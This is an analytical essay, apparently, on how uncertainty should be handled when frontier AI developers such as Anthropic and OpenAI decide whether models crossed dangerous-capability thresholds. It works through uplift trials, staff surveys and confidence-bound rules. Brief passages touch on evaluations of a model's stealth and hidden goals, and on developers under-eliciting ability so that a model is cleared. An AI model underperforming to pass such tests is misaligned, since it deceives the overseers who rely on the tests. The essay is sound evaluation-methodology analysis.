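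This middle zone resembles the "conditional pass" that laboratories give to an item inside the guard band. But laboratories base the width of a guard band on the measurement uncertainty, and Anthropic does not derive the zone's 30-point width that way. A score of 49% rules the level out even if another run might easily have given 52%.

Anthropic's rule-out tests also work as early warnings because they are easier than the dangerous task. One suite consists of scaled-down research projects, and Anthropic reasons that a model that fails most of them could not do a junior researcher's job. This inference is sound if a model with the dangerous ability would almost always pass the easier test. The safety margin then depends on how much easier the test is than the task, and the developer can estimate it only by knowing how often a capable model or person would score below the pass mark.

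For most automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score that any version of the model achieved, which errs on the safe side. If five versions are equally capable and their scores are normally distributed, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the practice adds a margin of roughly that size for variation between runs. It adds no margin for an unlucky choice of tasks or for a prompt that fails to bring out the model's ability in any version.

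When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can treat it as if it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5 in August. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the reasoning version of GPT-5 could do this, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. OpenAI had already done the same for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

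This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as the nuclear regulators do. A false alarm also does relatively little harm once the safeguards exist, which justifies acting at a low probability. Neither company has said at what probability it would stop taking precautions. Hardly anyone could prove that a current model gives a novice no meaningful help, so a developer has to draw the line somewhere between "definitive evidence" and "cannot exclude", which could be as far apart as 99% and 1%.

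### Claude Opus 4.5 at the bar

Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 already had the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, and the question was whether it had reached either of two higher thresholds. One, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The other, CBRN-4, was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In its system card for the model, Anthropic reported several results close to the bars it had set:

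| Test | Bar | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio, experts planning how to reconstruct a virus | Above 2 | 1.97 |
| Critical failures in the assisted experts' plans (out of 18) | Below 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Coding problems that take people over an hour | Above 50% | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Scaled-down AI research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Short computational biology tasks | Six separate bars | 3 of 6 crossed |
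| Basic bioinformatics | Human experts' 0.623 | 0.732 |

Anthropic gives no interval for any of these results in the text. For the coding problems, the exact method for success rates gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 62%. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 21 or fewer of the 45 problems 38% of the time, so the result hardly distinguishes a model just below 50% from one just above it. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 50%, Anthropic would have needed a score of 16 or lower.

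That interval is for the model's success rate on all problems of this kind, but the bar applies to the average over ten trials on these 45 problems. With 450 attempts, the 95% interval for that average extends at most 4.6 points either way, or from about 42% to 51%. At its widest, this interval still includes the bar, though it would be narrower if the model consistently solved some problems and consistently failed others.

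The uplift ratio is closer still to 2. The assisted group's average score was 66.8%, which implies about 33.9% for the group with only the internet. If the internet-only group had scored 33.4%, half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have been 2. If the ratio had the same relative standard uncertainty as Opus 4's in the weapons-acquisition trial, about 19%, there would have been about a 47% chance that the true ratio was above 2. Clearing the model at 95% confidence would then have required a measured ratio of about 1.4 or lower.

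The ratio also depends on how long the participants had. Anthropic gave them four days in this trial and two in an earlier trial with Opus 4, and the unassisted group did better with the extra time. The ratio therefore rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, although the gain from using the model rose from about 22 percentage points to 33. The change between the two models would look much larger against a threshold stated as a difference in percentage points, and the measurements don't show whether the ratio or the difference better reflects the danger.

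The score on the research projects was 0.004 above the bar. Distinguishing that gap from noise at k = 2 requires a standard uncertainty of at most 0.002. If the score were a simple success rate, that would require about 60,000 independent tasks.

### Deciding by survey and judgement

Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" the levels below which Anthropic could easily rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold, so Anthropic asked 18 of its technical employees to assess the model. Most were among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research work. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its effect on their productivity was below 3×.

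None of the 18 staff surveyed thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two, with caveats, called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. If the 18 had been a random sample, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of such users who would say it had crossed the threshold would be 15%, far below half. Sampling error was therefore not the survey's main weakness. A belief that all the staff shared, for instance about what a junior researcher does, would be a systematic effect, which surveying more colleagues would not have averaged out.

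Whether the productivity condition was met depended on the choice of statistic. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or 2×, which is below the required level, while the mean was 220%, or 3.2×, which is above it. Using the median seems sensible because it limits the effect of a few overenthusiastic answers, and people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. However, the people with the highest estimates may have been the ones who had learned to get the most out of the model, and a test for a dangerous ability should give their experience extra weight.

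As with earlier models, an internal team reviewed and criticised the testers' report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They concluded that Opus 4.5 crossed neither threshold. Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling out the thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult", and that the rule-out for CBRN-4 was less clear than it would have liked. Much of that doubt came from limited knowledge of state weapons programmes and what those programmes lack, which no coverage factor on a test score can capture.

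Critics thought the evidence was too thin. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong post, quotes Hjalmar Wijk's objection that Anthropic had provided "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration". Wijk did not think the model was about to cause such an acceleration, and he suspected that the staff's estimates were inflated, but he objected that Anthropic's published evidence did not rule one out. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey again in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

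Anthropic argued in the system card that it had set the thresholds low on purpose. It called those for the virus trial "highly conservative", since a single critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable and the plans averaged 5.8. It also said that reaching them would have been an important signal of increasing capability, not proof of danger. This is a fair point, and ILAC makes the same one about published limits that already contain a guard band. If real danger starts well above a ratio of 2, a result of 1.97 needs no further margin.

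A later argument by one of METR's staff lends some support to the productivity bar too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' work. Doubling the overall pace would therefore take a labour speed-up of perhaps 4 to 9 times, so a 3× bar is somewhat below even the bottom of that range.

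Anthropic has not said how much margin the other bars contain. It also said that it might revise the bars for the virus trial as it learned more. Such revisions are reasonable in a young field, but a developer that moves a bar as its models approach it could end up using the same undisclosed margin to excuse several models in a row.

Anthropic also treated Opus 4.5 differently from Opus 4. It applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 in May after an inconclusive result, but when benchmarks for Opus 4.5 were inconclusive in November, it looked for other evidence that the model was below the threshold. The cost rule can justify the difference if the next set of safeguards was much more expensive or the evidence from other sources was much stronger, but Anthropic did not present the decision that way.

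Anthropic avoided having to decide whether each new model had crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold. Besides security measures that were already in place, the threshold required a written argument that the model was not pursuing dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic promised to write one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, to avoid "difficult calls about edge cases". When a safeguard takes little effort, applying it regardless of the threshold seems better than using any coverage factor, because measurement error then can't lead to a false clearance.

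### The 2026 revision

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

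Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution whenever a model was in the zone. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and "we can't rule it out" proved a weak argument for doing so. A one-sided bound has the same limitation. It can justify caution by the developer that calculates it, but persuading others of a danger takes evidence that the threshold has been crossed, as in guarded rejection.

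Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduces risk reports, published every three to six months, which assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic also dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because they think the lost commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive because of the added transparency. They also report one of Anthropic's own reasons for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. In terms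 of the cost rule, false alarms were so expensive for the developer that its own interest favoured a small margin. Lowering that cost should make the declarations more honest, but it also reduces the protection they trigger. Williams and Freund add that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### A threshold met on expectation

The revision replaced the two old thresholds for AI research with one. After changes in April and July, Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace its researchers, or if two conditions both hold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and it must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". In July, for example, it decided that a steady pace of progress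 would not count even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Changes like this alter the measurand, so a model's status can change without any new measurement.

The first results were again very close to the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

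In November METR published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this factor as roughly 1.3 to 3. If that is a 95% interval, the relative standard uncertainty is about 21%. At that uncertainty, a measured factor of 1.97 leaves about a 47% chance that the true factor is above 2, and ruling out a doubling at one-sided 95% confidence would require an estimate below about 1.4. The estimates also depend on the choice of data. By Mowshowitz's account, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised one from about 1.7 to 1.9.

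"Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a case of simple acceptance, with no guard band. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that July's models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If so, a false clearance in August would have done little harm, and the main harm was that readers of the public report got a more confident statement than the private one supported.

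Anthropic changed its position within days. Early in November, it wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision rested on expected progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that the system card and the amended prospectus can both be true, because the card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is heading.

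When models improve quickly, acting on a forecast lets a developer act sooner than waiting to observe a doubling with 95% confidence, which requires data from several models. METR similarly used the upper end of a projection in 2025 to allow for models that did not yet exist. But "expect" has no stated confidence level either. If it means "more likely than not", the trigger is a probability of 50%, which makes sense only if a false clearance is no worse than a false alarm. If a false clearance were 19 times as bad, Anthropic would have had to act once the probability reached 5%. With an uncertainty like METR's, it would have reached that point when the central estimate was still a factor of about 1.4.

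Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than the old policy implied. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its AI development more closely, and submit any heavily redacted risk report on models that cross the threshold to outside review. It has to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Outside review is valuable because readers cannot check the numbers themselves. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about them.

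### How far better measurement would help

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by an international group of AI safety researchers, argues that better measurement would shrink the margins that developers need. Halving the standard uncertainty halves the guard band at the same level of confidence. With 180 coding problems instead of 45, a band at k = 2 would shrink from about 15 percentage points to 7.5, and a developer could clear models that it now has to treat as doubtful. This benefits developers as well as the public, because it reduces false alarms without allowing more false clearances.

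Better tests would not have settled the results for Opus 4.5. Showing at k = 2 that a success rate of 47% is below 50% takes about 900 independent problems, and no feasible trial with human participants could distinguish an uplift ratio of 1.97 from 2. Models that improve steadily will sometimes score this close to a threshold, so a developer needs a rule for unresolved cases however good its tests become. Uncertainty about what a state weapons programme could do with a model would also remain. Tests would have to become faster as well as more precise, because a precise result for a model that the developer has already replaced is weak evidence about the model it is about to release.

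## How do the candidate rules compare on one case?

Claude Sonnet 4's result in the uplift trial is a useful test of the rules because they disagree about it. The model's uplift ratio was 1.70, against a limit of 2.8. On the logarithmic scale, the standard uncertainty is 0.194, with 11 degrees of freedom (11.8 rounded down). A rule with coverage factor k therefore gives an upper bound of

1.70 × e^(0.194k)

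and clears the model if this bound is below 2.8. The calculations in the table are not Anthropic's. The last column gives the chance of a false alarm for a model with a true ratio of 1.5, assuming normal errors and the same standard uncertainty.

| Rule | k | Upper bound | Does Sonnet 4 clear? | A true 1.5 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0 | 1.70 | Yes | under 0.1% |
| One-sided 95%, Student's t | 1.80 | 2.41 | Yes | 8% |
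| k = 2 | 2 | 2.51 | Yes | 11% |
| One-sided 99%, Student's t | 2.72 | 2.88 | No | 31% |
| One-sided 95%, single peak | 2.81 | 2.93 | No | 34% |
| k = 3 | 3 | 3.04 | No | 41% |
| One-sided 99.9%, Student's t | 4.03 | 3.71 | No | 79% |
| One-sided 95%, any shape | 4.36 | 3.96 | No | 87% |
| k = 5 | 5 | 4.48 | No | 96% |

Sonnet 4 clears whenever k is below 2.57. Three of the rules are meant to give 95% confidence, but their factors range from 1.80 to 4.36 because they are based on different assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. The 95% bound that holds for any shape is stricter than the 99.9% bound from Student's t.

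Student's t gives about a 1.3% chance that Sonnet 4's true ratio is above 2.8. With no other evidence, the cost rule would clear the model if a false clearance is at most about 75 times as bad as a false alarm. Fieller's method, which avoids the ratio, leads to the same decision in every row. Using the linear scale would also clear the model at 99%, at k = 3, and under the single-peak rule.

The point estimate is the only rule in the table that would also have cleared Claude Opus 4, which had about a 30% chance of being over the limit. People still use this rule. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, with no uncertainty given for either number.

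The strictest rules have the opposite problem. With nine people per group, the 99.9% rule clears only models with a measured ratio below 1.28, and the k = 5 rule clears only those below 1.06. A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help, so the k = 5 rule could clear only models that gave almost no help in the trial.

### More participants instead of a larger margin

A developer who wants 99.9% confidence can also run a larger trial. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, 17 people per group would be enough to clear Sonnet 4. The standard uncertainty would fall from 0.194 to 0.141, putting the ratio 3.53 standard uncertainties below the limit. The required factor would also fall, from 4.03 to about 3.5, because a larger sample gives more degrees of freedom. For 99.99% confidence, 24 people per group would be enough.

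The unassisted group accounts for 80% of the squared uncertainty, so it makes sense to add most of the extra people to that group. Testing 20 people without Claude and 10 with it would also reach 99.9%, with 30 participants instead of 34.

These are the smallest trials that could work, and a careful planner would want more people. Even if Sonnet 4's true ratio is exactly 1.70, a new trial with 17 people per group would give a higher ratio about half the time, and the model would then usually fail. For the model to have an 80% chance of passing, the trial needs about 25 people per group. With Fieller's method, the trial needs about 23 per group even if it gives exactly the same averages as before.

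A large trial can still give an imprecise estimate if few participants achieve the outcome it measures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that together model how to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The standard uncertainty on a logarithmic scale was about 0.61, three times that of Anthropic's much smaller trial, because only nine people succeeded. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a standard uncertainty of about 0.32.

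When the researchers counted partial progress, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. A graded score gives more information per participant than a pass or fail does, but someone then has to decide how much partial progress matters to a would-be attacker.

### An error that more participants do not reduce

All this assumes that the only errors are the kind that average out. Systematic errors do not. For Sonnet 4, with n people per group and a systematic uncertainty of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the combined standard uncertainty is

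u = √(0.339/n + 0.2²)

| People per group | Standard uncertainties below 2.8, scatter only | With a systematic uncertainty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.57 | 1.79 |
| 17 | 3.53 | 2.04 |
| 57 | 6.47 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 27.1 | 2.48 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.50 |

Even with a perfectly known u, 99.9% confidence requires a distance of 3.09, so no number of participants is enough. Reaching 99% would take about 57 per group. If the evaluator also admits that the 0.2 is reliable only to within about 50%, which gives it 2 degrees of freedom, the model doesn't clear even at 95% with any number of participants. (With so few degrees of freedom, this last result is only a rough guide.)

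The 0.2 is an assumption, but Anthropic's own trials suggest that it is not too large. Anthropic first reported an uplift ratio of about 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a few months later reported 1.53 for the same model under Deloitte's updated grading rubric. The difference is 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. The new rubric may well be better, but if the old one was closer to the truth and a similar correction applied to Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4's ratio would be about 2.3. That is still under the limit, but by less than one standard uncertainty.

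Independent methods can lower this floor. If two teams designed their own trials and rubrics, each with an independent systematic uncertainty of 0.2, the average of their results would have a systematic uncertainty of 0.14. With about 29 people per group in each trial, that average would be enough to clear Sonnet 4 at 99.9% confidence. After the first 20 or so participants, adding a second rubric would probably help more than adding people.

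### Realistic or "safe" uncertainties

When an evaluator has to guess the size of a systematic error, JCGM prefers to put the caution in a stated factor rather than in a high guess. One reason is that the rule for adding squares needs standard deviations. If the evaluator enters the largest conceivable error instead, the total has no clear meaning.

Suppose the evaluator's honest guess is 0.2 but they use 0.4 in the calculation. The combined uncertainty for the nine-person trial rises from 0.279 to 0.445, and at k = 2 the upper bound on the ratio rises from 2.97 to 4.14. The evaluator reports k = 2, but the margin is 3.2 times the 0.279 that their honest guess gives.

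Regulators of toxic chemicals had a similar argument in the 1990s. Adam Finkel, a member of a US National Research Council committee, made the opposing case in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. He argued that when the science is unsettled, the assessor should choose plausible assumptions that tend to overstate the risk. The public prefers errors in that direction, much as a traveller who might face a long airport queue would rather leave too early than too late.

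Finkel argues mathematically that wide uncertainty raises the average above the median. If the median estimate of a risk is X and the standard error is a factor of 10 either way, the average is 14X, close to the 90th percentile of 19X. An estimate that looks very cautious may therefore be little more than the average. This matters for estimates of expected harm, which can easily be wrong by a factor of 10, but hardly matters for the uplift ratio, where an uncertainty of 0.279 raises the average only 4% above the median.

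Finkel also argues that factors nobody has thought of may be more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, and this argument applies better to capability tests. A test that fails to bring out a model's full ability understates the risk, although the gap between a written plan and laboratory work probably has the opposite effect.

Other committee members replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, warning that if an assessment produces a single number from cautious assumptions, whoever picks the assumptions sets the policy. They also thought a bias towards cautious assumptions would discourage research, because new data would have trouble displacing them. In their example, better data on formaldehyde cut the upper estimate of cancer risk at one exposure level from 1.6% to 0.033%. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific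 Inference*, also defends keeping value judgements out of risk assessment. Many philosophers and statisticians disagree, because they think assessors must weigh the consequences of error when they choose a parameter.

The two sides were closer than this suggests. The reply objected only to using caution as the test for replacing a default once data exist, not to cautious defaults where data are missing. That division seems workable for a capability test. There is no good reason to inflate measured components, such as the scatter of scores. But when the size of a component is a guess, calling it "realistic" doesn't make it checkable, and a developer that wants to release a model has a motive to guess low.

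The evaluator can avoid part of the problem by publishing the guess for systematic uncertainty at which the verdict changes. If we treat the guess as exact, Sonnet 4 clears at 95% when the systematic uncertainty is 0.22 or less and fails when it is 0.23 or more. The change of 0.32 from one rubric to the next suggests that an error above 0.22 is plausible.

### A lower trigger for more testing

Some rules are meant to avoid a large margin by changing what happens after an unclear result. One is to set a low trigger and do more tests on any model that exceeds it, as developers already do with their early-warning tests.

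The trigger is also a clearance rule, because a model that scores below it gets no further scrutiny. A trigger at a ratio of 1.98 would therefore give only 95% confidence, as in the second row of the table. To get 99.9% confidence from the nine-person trial, the developer has to set the trigger at 1.28, which sends 79% of models with a true ratio of 1.5 on to a second test. But a false alarm now leads to another trial instead of months of unneeded safeguards, and the cost rule supports a stricter limit when false alarms are less burdensome. A second trial with 17 people per group would clear about 80% of those models with 99.9% confidence.

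This needs a second test that is better than the first, the money to run it, and a rule about the model's status until the test is done. Without that rule, the developer can release the model and test later. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 while it was still planning further analysis. Developers could also repeat the second test until the model passes, or choose an easier one. Giving a model two chances to pass can double the risk of a false clearance, so each stage needs 99.95% confidence to keep the total risk at 0.1%. If the second test uses the same rubric as the first, it will repeat any systematic error.

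Outsiders would find it hard to catch a developer that bent these rules. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests, so it is difficult for others to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They want a shared measurement procedure and a common minimum threshold, with each company free to be stricter.

### Deciding on the worst plausible distribution

An evaluator who doesn't trust any single error distribution can list several that fit the evidence, calculate the risk under each, and decide on the worst. The single-peak and any-shape rules are extreme versions of this, since they admit a vast range of distributions. A shorter list gives a milder rule. For Sonnet 4, these are the chances that the true ratio is above 2.8 if the error, in units of u, follows different curves:

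| Assumed distribution | Chance of being over the limit |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% |
| Student's t, 11 degrees of freedom | 1.3% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.1% |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 6.2% |

At 95%, the model clears if the list stops at 3 degrees of freedom but fails if it includes 2. Bailey's data on real measurements fit best with about 2 to 3, so they don't determine whether the list should include 2.

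Engineers have developed a similar method for safety-critical software. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe an assessor who can justify a few statements about the software's failure rate but not a complete prior distribution for it. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with those statements, finds the one that gives the worst answer after testing, and accepts the software only if even that answer is good enough.

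*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) works this out for self-driving cars. The claim is that a car causes at most p deaths per mile, where p is the rate for human drivers. The assessor has confidence θ, before any testing, that the car meets a much stricter engineering goal ε. In the worst prior, the failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ and only just worse than p otherwise. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

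θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The ordinary method needs 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. With a goal 100 times as strict as the human rate, the worst-prior method needs 476 million miles if θ is 10% and 69 million if θ is 90%. The worst-prior formula can also apply to a dangerous capability. To rule out a success rate of 1% with a goal of 0.1%, a developer would need 569 clean trials if θ is 10% and 83 if θ is 90%. The ordinary method would need 299.

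A rule that sounds conservative can therefore require much less testing than the standard one if the developer starts out confident. The obvious way to game the rule is to overstate that confidence, but a developer could also leave an unfavorable distribution off the list. Having someone else set and justify θ and the list before the test guards against both.

The self-driving study also considers a car whose software has changed since testing. After 69 million miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles, while one who is only 80% sure needs another 170 million, more than it took to clear the old version. Anthropic's trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, so on this approach it is much weaker evidence about the released model than the verdicts in the first table suggest.

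A prior that is conservative for one quantity may not be conservative for another. The worst prior for confidence in a bound differs from the worst prior for the expected failure rate, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that substituting one for the other gives overly optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad likewise call this kind of conservatism relative, not absolute.

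False alarms depend on the length of the list. The any-shape rule fails 87% of models with a true ratio of 1.5, while a list that ends at 3 degrees of freedom needs a factor of 2.35 at 95% and fails about 19% of them. Different dangers also become harder to compare. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* points out that some worst cases are less plausible than others, so a developer who compares worst cases across biology and cyber could spend the most on the danger with the least plausible one.

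### Who has to prove what

The last rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do, so a model counts as over the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is below. The rule still needs a confidence level, but the choice of level can matter less than who bears the burden. In the nine-person trial at 99% confidence, a model counts as below the threshold only if its measured ratio is under 1.65. If the burden were reversed, so that a model counted as over only when the evidence showed it, the cutoff at 99% would be 4.74, and a model with a true ratio of 4 would go without the stricter safeguards 81% of the time. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% with the burden on the developer moves the cutoff only from 1.98 to 1.28.

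The burden of proof also changes the developer's incentive to measure well. When the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, a noisy test makes false alarms more likely. At 99% confidence, a model with a true ratio of 1.5 has a 31% chance of failing with nine people per group, but about a 3% chance with 17. If the burden is reversed, a small, noisy trial helps the developer because it makes danger harder to prove.

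The rule needs a precise statement of what the model supposedly cannot do, and tests that a capable model would probably pass. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that includes Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found that the test results only weakly confirmed this, and that the safety case did not adequately define "stealth" or "basic situational awareness". A developer can exploit both weaknesses by making little effort to bring out the model's ability, so that it scores low enough to be cleared, or by narrowing a vague definition until the evidence fits.

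Some false alarms will persist however large the trial is. With a systematic uncertainty of 0.2, a model cannot be cleared at 99.9% confidence if its measured ratio is above about 1.5. The developer then has to keep the stricter safeguards, reduce the systematic uncertainty, or argue openly for a lower confidence level.
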